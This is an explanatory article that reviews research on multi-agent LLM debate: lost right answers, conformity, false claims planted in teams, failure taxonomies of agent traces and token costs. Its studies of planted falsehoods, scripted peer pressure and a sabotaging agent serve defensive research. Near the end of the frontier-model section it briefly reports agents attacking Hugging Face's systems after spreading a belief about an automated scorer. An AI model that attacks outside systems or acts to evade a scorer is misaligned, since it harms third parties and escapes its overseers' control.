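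The researchers chose β and δ to fit the measured curves, so the equation's close match to those curves is weaker support than it seems. They also assumed that each colleague influences an agent independently, which is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model. A notice in an agent's instructions also carries more authority than another agent's opinion. The equation doesn't include a right answer that competes with the false one, only a fixed chance that an agent drops the false claim. It therefore fits a bad instruction passing through a company's workflow better than a debate, where one agent's correct reasoning could persuade the others.

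## Experiments: what happens to right answers when agents debate

Agents give up some right answers when they debate. Small open models often did worse after debating than if they had simply voted beforehand or each rechecked their own work alone. Stronger models lost fewer right answers and sometimes did better after debating. Error rates came near Outshift's 75% only in unusual conditions, such as when questions were very hard or researchers had planted false claims.

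### Why researchers expected debate to help

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues, is the source of the usual form of debate. Their teams were copies of one model, on the idea that different copies would make different mistakes, and a majority vote settled the result. They reported better scores on arithmetic and reasoning tests.

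Outscoring a single agent is weak evidence that debate helps, though, because a debating team also gets more attempts at the question. Later researchers added stricter comparisons. In one, the agents vote before they talk. That vote accounted for most or all of the gain in tests by Choi and colleagues. In another, each agent reconsiders its answer without seeing anyone else's. If agents do equally well that way, the gain came from the second attempt rather than the conversation.

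Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) point out in *The Cost of Consensus* that early studies mostly used questions the models could already answer, which left few chances to see a debate go wrong.

### How agents lose right answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared teams' votes before and after debate. Each team had three agents and debated for two rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, or on the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Every team answered 100 questions from each of three tests: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The researchers repeated this five times. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for five of the ten teams.

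| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

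Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. School mathematics was the exception, with six of ten teams improving, perhaps because agents can check each other's arithmetic.

A majority of stronger agents didn't keep a team from getting worse. Llama is much better than Mistral at all three tests, yet two Llama agents debating with one Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 percentage points on each. Teams with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent also got worse in five of six comparisons, but by 2.2 points at most, which is within the margin of error.

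Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models too agreeable, but they did not test this. Their prompt may also have contributed. After each round, it presented the other agents' reasoning as advice and asked for an "updated answer", which could suggest to a model that it should change something.

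Bertalanič and Fortuna measured these changes with a loss rate, the share of right answers that agents abandoned after reading the others' responses, and a recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that they corrected. Each team had ten copies of one small open model, which gave their first answers in round one. In rounds two and three, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning.

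A team can lose accuracy even if its recovery rate is the higher of the two, because a team that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. If both rates stayed the same from round to round, average accuracy would settle where losses and recoveries cancel out:

accuracy = recovery rate / (recovery rate + loss rate)

On hard academic questions, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery rate of 18.9% and a loss rate of 12.9%. The formula gives 59%, and 59.9% of the agents' answers were right after the third round. Agents that started above that level would have fallen to it. On hard mathematics, Ministral 3 8B had a recovery rate of 10.7% and a loss rate of 70.0%. The formula gives 13%, and the actual figure was 14.4%, compared with 24.7% for a single Ministral agent answering once.

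### Debate compared with a second attempt alone

To test whether seeing other agents' reasoning helped, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran two comparison groups. In one, agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's (self-correction). In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated questions. Every condition except the single agent ended in a vote among ten agents. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers college physics and mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

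| Model and test | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Irrelevant reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

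Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. The Qwen mathematics result is the best supported because it used 1,017 questions, while the others used 100 each. All were run three times.

In the Qwen mathematics row, the apparent benefit of debate also depends on the comparison. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents was right on only 39.7% of questions, so no vote at that stage could have scored higher. Debate then reached 58.8%, slightly below the 61.0% reached by agents working alone. The prompt had limited first answers to four lines, so a second attempt of any kind may have helped by giving the model more room to calculate.

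Ministral's failures on mathematics are a clearer case of debate doing harm. In 100 of its 300 debates, the team ended up wrong on a question that self-correction got right. At least one agent had started with the right answer in 96 of those 100 debates, and most of the agents had in 56, or about 19% of all 300. An equivalent count from Outshift would show how much harm its debates did.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5% of agents in these small-model teams ended a debate with the answer most common among their peers, which they attribute to conformity. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include agents that had held the majority's answer all along. In a follow-up with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 95.4%, even though agents abandoned none of their right answers in the last round. The loss rate better indicates how many agents yielded to their peers.

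The follow-up tests were smaller and gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on hard mathematics after debate and 63.0% after self-correction. But a mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% after debate and 50.0% after self-correction. It also did much better than debating teams of either model alone. On the academic questions, the mixed team did slightly better than all-Llama teams but much worse than all-Ministral teams. Both mixed-team results come from one run of 100 questions.

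### Teams with one strong member

Small copies of one model can gain little information from each other. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) instead tested teams of four different models, some of which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents answered separately, talked for four rounds without assigned roles, and then voted. The researchers also ran a standard debate and a vote without discussion. Each test had 100 questions.

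| Test | Vote without discussion | Debate | Open discussion | Best single model | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 83% | 87% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 80% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 48% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 26% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
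| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 70% | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Both kinds of discussion beat the vote on every test, the opposite of what most of the small-model teams showed. They gained most on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29% alone and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. Discussion gives a strong agent a chance to convince three weaker ones that could otherwise outvote it.

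The title's claim about experts depends on a demanding standard. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%, but "expert" means whichever agent was right on each question, which nobody could know in advance. Open discussion came within two points of the best single model on four of the five tests. It was far behind only on MATH-500, where all four models were old and fairly weak. A company would still have done about as well using the best model alone.

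The researchers then told each team which agent had the most expertise on the question, without saying that its answer was right. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 28% to 36%, still well below the 47.5% of questions on which at least one agent had started with the right answer. Agents therefore had trouble identifying the expert, and often failed to follow it even when told which one it was.

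A second set of tasks shows why. In an exercise from organisational psychology, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent received NASA's expert reasoning, and the others had instructions to start from that agent's full ranking and avoid compromises. The team's error, measured as the total distance from NASA's ranking, was 25.4, compared with 14.8 for the expert alone. A team of four experts scored 16.2, so talking did little harm when everyone had the same knowledge. The errors came from the others bargaining over the expert's ranking, for example by proposing to meet halfway on the value of a heater, and teams that compromised more did worse.

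These tasks used older, cheaper models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini), and agents can compromise more easily on a ranking than on a multiple-choice question. But the tasks resemble the sales deal in VentureBeat's account, in which each agent represents a department, more closely than a school mathematics test does. In another task, each agent held private facts about one candidate in a student election. The teams' error was 66% higher than that of one agent with all the facts, but only 17% higher once every agent knew who held which facts. Both figures have wide margins of error.

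Compromise also had a benefit. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, teams did almost as well as before, perhaps because the others diluted its bad advice just as they diluted the expert's good advice.

### Consensus, votes and extra rounds

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found in *Voting or Consensus?* that whether requiring agents to agree makes their answers worse depends on the task. They gave three agents, all running on the small Llama 3 8B, different expert personas and compared seven ways of reaching a decision. Under the consensus rules, agents talked until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted.

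Consensus outscored voting by an average of 2.8 points on three knowledge tests, but voting did better by 13.2 points on three reasoning tests. The researchers suggest that repeated checks catch factual errors, while voting lets agents keep several lines of reasoning open.

Most of voting's average advantage came from a set of murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, the advantage was 0.2 points. The small model had trouble following the instructions in the consensus version of the murder mysteries. The larger Llama 3 70B followed them, and the big gap disappeared. With that model, teams rarely beat a single agent that reasoned step by step.

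Agents debated for an average of 3.4 rounds under the voting rules, compared with 1.4 under the consensus rules. The shorter debates may partly explain why the consensus rules did better on knowledge tests, so the result also doesn't show that voting without discussion does worse on knowledge questions.

Other results from the same experiments support keeping agents apart at first. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points when every agent drafted its own answer before reading the others'. It rose by 7.4 points when agents saw only each other's latest solutions and had no conversation. Increasing the rounds of discussion from one to ten lowered accuracy slightly, and adding agents raised it slightly.

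Kaesberg and colleagues also asked agents to challenge a finished answer. Agents that had read the discussion challenged it about 10% less often than agents that saw only the answer, and about 60% less often on StrategyQA. A reviewer who hasn't followed the debate may therefore be more willing to question the answer.

### Large groups that split

More agents can also prevent a false consensus without producing a right answer. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent only a small piece of one country's flag. The agents, all running on GPT-4o, exchanged messages in random pairs and tried to name the country. Groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents.

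Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and declined in larger groups. As groups grew, fewer reached a wrong consensus, in which at least 85% of agents named the same wrong country. More of them split, with no country reaching 85% and at least two each named by a quarter of the agents. In one example with the French flag, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 agents split between France and Peru.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the pieces point clearly to the right flag, 2% point clearly to a particular wrong one, and the rest are ambiguous. The chance that at least one of N agents gets a piece of a given kind is 1 − (1 − a)^N, where a is that kind's share of the pieces.

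| Agents | Someone has clear evidence for the right flag | Someone has clear evidence for the wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 73% |

A group of four agents will often have no decisive evidence, and chance can lead them to agree on a wrong country. A group of sixteen will probably include an agent that can recognise the flag and none that is firmly mistaken. A group of sixty-four will probably include both kinds, and each side keeps winning over undecided agents. This explains the shift from wrong consensus to splits. To reproduce the decline in accuracy as well, Pavlova and Tanaka had to assume that undecided agents adopt one of the answers more easily.

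In an interview with Engelland (2026), *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Pavlova said the researchers had expected accuracy to level off and were surprised when it fell. The best team size is unlikely to be 16 in other settings. Shaw notes that the number is specific to this task, model and way of communicating (*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article from NTT Research, where both researchers work).

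Outshift's teams of five are near the small end of this range, where wrong consensus was more common. The comparison holds only if Outshift's agents had different information. In the flag game, it often makes sense for agents to listen to others, who have seen something new. When every agent could read all the others' reports, instructions encouraging them to pay more attention to those reports raised the share of right final answers from 54% to 81%. In a debate where all the agents have read the same question, another agent's answer is just another attempt at the same problem and adds no new evidence.

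### False claims planted in a team

Several researchers have tested what happens when an agent starts with false information. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave one team member a false statement and measured how far it spread. The teams worked on 226 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and the running of software systems. A separate language model read every later response and judged whether it endorsed or relied on the false statement.

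The share of influenced responses was 17.7% with GPT-4.1 mini, 20.7% with Qwen-3.5-35B and 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. Falsehoods spread further when they were more plausible. These rates are far lower than those of Xie and colleagues, whose planted notice reached every agent in five of six frameworks. But Xie and colleagues counted the agents that eventually adopted the notice, while Mazumder and colleagues counted individual responses, including those from agents the claim had not yet reached or had failed to convince. Neither figure is the share of teams that ended up with a wrong result.

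Pressure from a united group is much harder to resist. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading a conversation in which all the other agents supported the same wrong answer. In a tougher version, five agents played scripted parts: one proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one stressed that everybody agreed, one posed as an authority, and one raised doubts but then accepted the answer.

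| Model | Wrong alone | Wrong after an ordinary group | Wrong after the five scripted roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 74.8% |

After the scripted conversation, GPT-5 abandoned 31% of the correct answers it had given alone, and Qwen3-235B abandoned 69%. Qwen3-235B is a large model that was nearly as accurate as the others on its own, so its ability to answer correctly didn't keep it from changing its answers.

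This experiment tested one agent under pressure rather than a debate, since the other agents could not change their minds. In a real debate, a dissenter with a good argument might persuade another agent, and the group would no longer be united. The experiment is closest to the last stage of the tank example, when only agent A had the right answer.

### How far the findings apply to frontier models

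Stronger models appear to give up fewer right answers, but their teams can still end up almost unanimous. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen3-8B, a small model but much more accurate than the others they tried, with its reasoning mode on, so that it worked through each problem at length before answering. In each round of revision, fewer than 1% of agents switched from right to wrong. On the academic questions, debate reached 90% accuracy, compared with 87% for self-correction and 86% for a vote before any discussion. On mathematics, debate made almost no difference. Each test had 100 questions, so these gaps amount to only a few questions. Agreement was around 98% on both tests, so unanimity barely helped identify which answers were wrong.

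Recent models also differ in how firmly they hold a position. Pavlova and Tanaka showed single agents a piece of flag that matched only one country, along with a growing number of messages naming another. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept to what they could see. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave the answer in the messages more often as their number grew.

The large losses among small open models are therefore a poor guide to how teams of frontier models would handle ordinary test questions. Experiments by Pappu and colleagues suggest that such teams gain from discussion when one member is clearly stronger, while those by Xu and colleagues suggest that they remain vulnerable when all members but one are wrong. Both studies used models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with stronger ones. Neither reports how often a team of frontier models, left to debate freely, unanimously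 agreed on a wrong answer, so their results can't be compared directly with Outshift's.

False beliefs can spread among advanced agents outside the laboratory. Pavlova and Tanaka describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few agents had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify some solutions. They spread this belief on a shared message board, and it helped motivate the attack.

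### Which results resemble Outshift's 75%

In several other experiments, teams also agreed, or nearly agreed, on wrong answers, but at rates far below Outshift's 75%. The closest result came from Qwen2.5-32B on hard mathematics, where debating teams were wrong on 41% of questions. On average, 96.5% of a team's agents gave the same answer, so even if all the disagreement had been in the teams that were wrong, more than nine in ten of their agents would have agreed on average. In *From Debate to Decision*, 17% to 24% of debates ended in false consensus.

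Other experiments come close to 75% in size but differ in an important way.

| Experiment | Wrong final answers | Wrong without debate | Difference from Outshift's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral on hard mathematics (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 79% | 52% with self-correction | On average, only 42% of a team's agents shared the most common answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Pappu and colleagues) | 72% to 74% | 71% for GPT-5 alone | Final answers came from a vote, and the study doesn't report unanimity |
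| Questions that a single agent consistently got wrong (Liu and colleagues) | 78% | 86% with a vote | The researchers chose questions that defeat the model |
| Qwen3-235B facing five scripted agents (Xu and colleagues) | 75% | 25% alone | The other agents could not change their answers |

In two of the four experiments, the questions were so hard that the agents would mostly have failed without debate, and debate was no worse than a vote. In the Ministral experiment, debate did hurt accuracy, but the agents ended up split among different answers. Only the scripted group made a usually correct model wrong three-quarters of the time.

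The 75% rate of false consensus would therefore be in line with earlier work if Outshift used very hard questions or planted errors. If its agents were usually right on their own and debated freely, the rate would be several times higher than the comparable rates in these experiments.

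## Recorded sessions: where agent teams go wrong

Agent teams make mistakes even in most sessions that end well. Two large collections of traces, from Berkeley and Virginia Tech, suggest which mistakes are common and how often teams recover from them. The Virginia Tech debates support Outshift's view that agents often agree before checking. The Berkeley traces give much weaker support to Outshift's emphasis on misaligned goals.

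### How researchers study traces

Researchers collect sessions, usually by running existing agent systems on standard tasks with known answers. They then read the traces and label each failure they find, such as repeating a step or ignoring another agent. A trace can have several labels. The Berkeley traces averaged more than 15,000 lines of text, so people labelled a small sample and a language model labelled most of the rest.

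Labels are useful only if different readers apply them in the same way. A common measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two readers each find a failure in 90% of traces and give the same verdict on 90% of all traces, kappa is only 0.44, because they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If both readers find a failure in every session, as Outshift did, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined.

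Traces are weak evidence about causes, because most labelling studies only show which failures tend to accompany bad results. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes one way to address this problem. Its developers trained a tool on sessions they had replayed with changes or deliberately broken, so they knew which step was responsible.

### The Berkeley collection

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined seven agent systems. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company. In another, AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. The researchers chose tasks each system was meant to handle and avoided artificially difficult ones. Even so, the six systems they scored failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. The models were mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old.

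ChatDev got only a third of its tasks right. Going by the accuracy figures in Newsroom America, Outshift's ChatDev sessions would have had overall accuracy that low only if most of them had three failures. If fewer did, Outshift probably used a stronger model, easier tasks or a looser measure of accuracy.

The Berkeley researchers built their list of failures from problems that experts found in over 150 traces from five of the systems, spending more than 20 hours each on the reading. Three of the experts then labelled five traces separately and agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24. They rewrote, merged and split the definitions and tried again on new traces until they reached 0.88. The researchers then gave OpenAI's o1 model written instructions for applying the labels. Its labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77, which made it practical to extend the collection to 1,642 traces.

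The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **System design:** agents disobey the task instructions, repeat steps or don't recognise when to stop.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** agents ignore one another, drift off the task or act against their own reasoning.
- **Task verification:** agents stop too early, check too little or approve faulty work.

In an early version based on about 200 traces, these groups made up 42%, 37% and 21% of the recorded failures. In the full collection, misalignment accounts for 32%. The shares depend on which systems and tasks the researchers included, so they are not rates for agent teams in general.

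The public dataset, *MAD*, shows which of the 14 failures each session contains. At least one ChatDev session has none of the six misalignment failures, but Outshift found that agents misread each other in every ChatDev session it examined. Outshift may have used a broader definition, a more sensitive detector or different sessions.

### Whether a third of failures came from misaligned goals

VentureBeat, citing the Berkeley study, writes that roughly a third of agent failures "could be attributed to misaligned goals". That figure matches the study's share for inter-agent misalignment, but the category covers much more than goals.

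| Failure in the misalignment group | Share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts off the task or withholds information (two modes combined) | 8.2% |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| **Total** | **32.3%** |

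The most common failure, about two-fifths of the group, doesn't require conflict between agents. For example, an agent might conclude that it should test a program and then submit it untested, even when working alone.

In VentureBeat's example, an engineering team builds for 100,000 users in total when the customer meant 100,000 at once. This best fits the failure mode of not asking for clarification. Together with drifting off the task and withholding information, that mode accounts for 15% of failures, which is a generous estimate of the share due to misaligned goals. None of the 14 failure modes describes Pandey's main concern, that agents pursue the separate incentives of their roles.

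Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 traces with a misalignment label, most of them from MetaGPT. In 39 of these (16%), one agent had clearly failed to take account of what another knew, believed or intended. In one case, a supervisor didn't realise that the Spotify agent needed an access token rather than an account password. Ishfaq and Melo excluded another 258 traces from mathematics tasks because the second "agent" only ran code and so had no beliefs or intentions to misjudge.

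The 16% figure probably underestimates such misunderstandings, because Ishfaq and Melo kept only cases they could turn into a clear test question. But it still suggests that a misalignment label is poor evidence that two agents misunderstood each other.

Berkeley's figures could also miss problems that Outshift cares about. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the Berkeley labels come from teams with a shared workspace and a single piece of software directing them. Some failures arise only when agents serve different owners and hold private information, as they might in a deal between several companies. Conflicting goals could be more common among such agents.

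The Berkeley list has no label for false consensus either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match its own teams' forecasting failures to the list's 14 modes. One team had moved towards a midpoint between its members' estimates, and no mode fitted that case cleanly. The Berkeley study therefore helps little in judging Outshift's 75% figure.

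### Failed debates at Virginia Tech

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied agreement directly in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, running 7,300 tasks covering medicine, finance, ethics, coding, general knowledge and questions that require combining several facts. The teams usually had three, five or seven agents, running on open models that ranged from very small to fairly large. In most non-coding tasks, the agents debated until they agreed, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

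The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, or 49%. Pitre and colleagues analysed the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. A small OpenAI model summarised each debate and sorted its errors into six broad categories and a set of narrower ones. To check the categories, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93% of those errors fitted one of the narrower categories. When they then used the categories, the overlap between annotators was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means they chose identical sets.

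Premature consensus, in which agents agree before anyone has checked whether the answer is right, appeared in 60% of all failures. The rate was 71% in the six non-coding subjects, so it must have been lower in coding. Agents often treated the agreement itself as evidence that the answer was right, or stuck to an answer that one of them had proposed early.

The 71% is a share of failed debates, while Outshift's 75% is a share of all debates. Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 1,913 failures, which is 26% of the 7,300 runs. Even if all of those teams ended in unanimous agreement, the rate would be about a third of Outshift's.

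On some tasks, though, teams were wrong more often than in Outshift's debates. They failed on 83–95% of the harder coding problems and, when they had no documents to consult, on 82–88% of one set of multi-step questions. These figures include teams that never agreed, but they again suggest that hard questions may explain Outshift's rate.

### What happens when agents first read each other's answers

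Errors peaked in round 2, when agents first saw each other's answers. In round 1, most errors came from a single agent reasoning badly or misreading the question. In round 2, fewer errors came from these causes and more came from agents agreeing with one another. In later rounds, a growing share were failures to correct an earlier mistake.

This pattern fits the idea that individual mistakes become group mistakes during the first exchange. But agents can't follow a majority before they have seen one, and part of the peak also comes from how the researchers chose the debates. They left out failures that ended in round 1, so every failed debate in the sample reached round 2, while fewer reached rounds 3, 4 and 5.

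When agents agreed before any exchange and the debate ended after one round, their answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. This is roughly what Condorcet's theorem predicts for agents that answer separately, but easy questions probably explain much of the difference, since immediate agreement often means that most of the agents could answer the question.

After reaching a premature consensus, teams ignored a correction in 16.5% of debates, 1.6 times the rate at the same stage of debates without an earlier premature consensus. Teams also reached a premature consensus after ignoring a correction. Pitre and colleagues caution that these sequences don't establish causes, and a confusing question could produce both errors.

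The agents' confidence was a poor indicator of whether a debate had failed. On average, it rose by 10.5 points out of 100 in failed debates and by 5.5 points in successful ones. By the last round, agents were 89% confident in failed debates and 93% confident in successful ones.

### How often a wrong majority recovers

Pitre and colleagues also compared the majority's first answer with the team's final one. This comparison needs no judgement about what counts as an error, only the right answer to each question. Across the six non-coding subjects, the debates divided as follows:

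- 20.7% started with a wrong majority and ended right
- 40.6% started with a wrong majority and stayed wrong
- 35.0% started with a right majority and stayed right
- 3.6% started with a right majority and ended wrong

About a third of wrong majorities recovered (20.7 out of 61.3), and about 9% of right majorities were lost. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Debates starting with a wrong majority | Wrong majorities that recovered | Right majorities that ended wrong |
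|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 63% | 20% | 5% |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 59% | 42% | 12% |
| Harder multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 79% | 21% | 8% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 46% | 29% | 3% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 93% | 61% | 5% |
| Ethics | 30% | 11% | 17% |

Overall, 39% of teams started with a majority for the right answer, and 56% ended with the right answer. The share rose in every subject except ethics. These results are more favourable to discussion than those of most of the experiments with small models, but some teams also had tools, documents or an active supervisor, so the gain didn't necessarily come from agents persuading one another.

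The medical result needs particular caution. Only 7% of the medical debates started with a majority for the right answer, but 63% ended with the right answer. In half of the medical debates, at least one agent failed to give a usable answer at least once, most often because it reasoned about the question without choosing an option. If many first answers were missing, some of the apparent recoveries were agents stating an answer for the first time.

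Ethics was the only subject in which debate did more harm than good. In 12% of ethics debates, the majority started out right and ended up wrong, while in 3% it went from wrong to right. An agent can redo a calculation or look up a fact, but it has no similar way to settle a moral judgement. Many business decisions, such as the terms of Pandey's sales deal, are also hard to check during a discussion.

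A correct minority usually lost. In 13.5% of all debates, at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer but the team ended wrong. In 5.8%, such an agent ended on the winning side. Teams of five, the size Outshift used, did somewhat worse on this measure (14.7% and 4.1%). They gave a wrong final answer in 43% of debates, and in most of those the majority had been wrong from the start.

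### Errors in debates that succeeded

Outshift's finding that every session contained a failure is less worrying because successful debates usually contain errors too. Pitre and colleagues had a model list the errors in 500 successful debates from the six non-coding subjects, without showing it the outcomes. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates, and an average of 2.4 per debate.

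Even teams that are doing well would probably have a failure in almost every session. Successful and failed debates differed more in the types of error they contained than in whether they contained any.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding the task | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from a mistake or disagreement | 37% | 94% |
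| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Teams that succeeded made reasoning errors as often as teams that failed, but failures to recover were far more common in debates that ended with the wrong answer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the Berkeley labels to its own agents, similarly found that some failures are a normal part of the work. With the Gemini-3-Flash model, its agents repeated steps in 71% of successful sessions and 59% of failed ones.

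The large gaps in the table come partly from how the model labelled the debates. Its instructions for the failed debates were to explain why each one had failed, with "premature consensus" given as an example label. Its instructions for the successful debates were different and didn't include the outcome. A model that has been told the answer was wrong can easily label the agreement as premature, when the same conversation might look like efficient teamwork if the answer were right.

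Pitre and colleagues also labelled a smaller set of 152 pairs of debates, in which this could not happen. Both debates in a pair were on the same question, but only one reached the right answer. The model doing the labelling wasn't told which was which. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates (44%), split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. Unresolved disagreements were also about as common in both.

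The smaller set used a different labelling model and mostly longer debates, so it doesn't refute the first result. The labels were also fairly unstable: when the researchers had the model check for premature consensus twice, the two runs agreed on 81% of debates (kappa 0.62). But the paired comparison is fairer, because both debates in a pair had the same question and labelling instructions. It suggests that agents often agree without checking and happen to be right, and that the gap between 71% and 20% greatly overstates how well premature consensus predicts failure.

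Whether a team recovers from an error is still a better guide to how the debate ends than whether it makes one. The 94% in the table is weak evidence for this, because a team that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. The majority answers are better evidence because they don't depend on the labels. Of the debates that ended right, 37% had started with a wrong majority. Without those recoveries, only 35% of all debates would have ended right, instead of 56%.

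Outshift has reported how many failures its ChatDev sessions contained, but not how many of them the agents corrected before finishing. The share corrected would be the useful figure.

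## Token costs and dashboards as signs of quality

The size of the token bill doesn't show whether a team of agents got the right answer. Vijoy Pandey is right that agents can save tokens by giving in early, and that ordinary monitoring software won't detect this. But longer debates often cost several times as much without being more accurate, and some of the extra tokens only produce more agreement on the same mistake.

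### Pandey's argument

As VentureBeat reports it, the argument has four steps:

1. Agents that give in early skip much of the work of arguing and checking, so they use fewer tokens.
2. A cost report shows the session as cheap, which looks efficient.
3. Monitoring tools track response times, errors and spending. None of these gets worse when a team agrees on a wrong answer, so no alarm goes off.
4. A falling bill can therefore mean that the agents dropped a disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

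The article gives no token counts, and Outshift does not appear to have published any elsewhere. It is also unclear whether Pandey meant that the failed debates used fewer tokens than Outshift's successful debates or fewer than a proper debate should need. A fair test would compare failed and successful debates on the same questions, because debates on easy questions also use few tokens.

### How the cost of a debate grows

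Agents in a debate spend most of their tokens reading one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the total when each agent reads the others' latest answers:

tokens = n × R × (q + a) + (R − 1) × n × (n − 1) × a

Here n is the number of agents, R the number of rounds, q the length of the question and a the length of an answer. The first part covers reading the question and writing an answer in every round. The second part covers reading the other agents' answers from round 2 onwards.

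Suppose five agents debate a 200-token question and each writes a 300-token answer in every round. The first round uses 5 × 500 = 2,500 tokens. Each later round uses another 2,500, plus 5 × 4 × 300 = 6,000 for the agents to read one another's answers.

| Agents | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 4,800 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 11,000 | 19,500 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 37,000 | 69,000 |

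The five agents in the three-round debate write only 4,500 of the 19,500 tokens. If they reread the whole conversation each time instead of just the latest answers, the total rises to 30,000. Model providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the cost rises less steeply than the token count.

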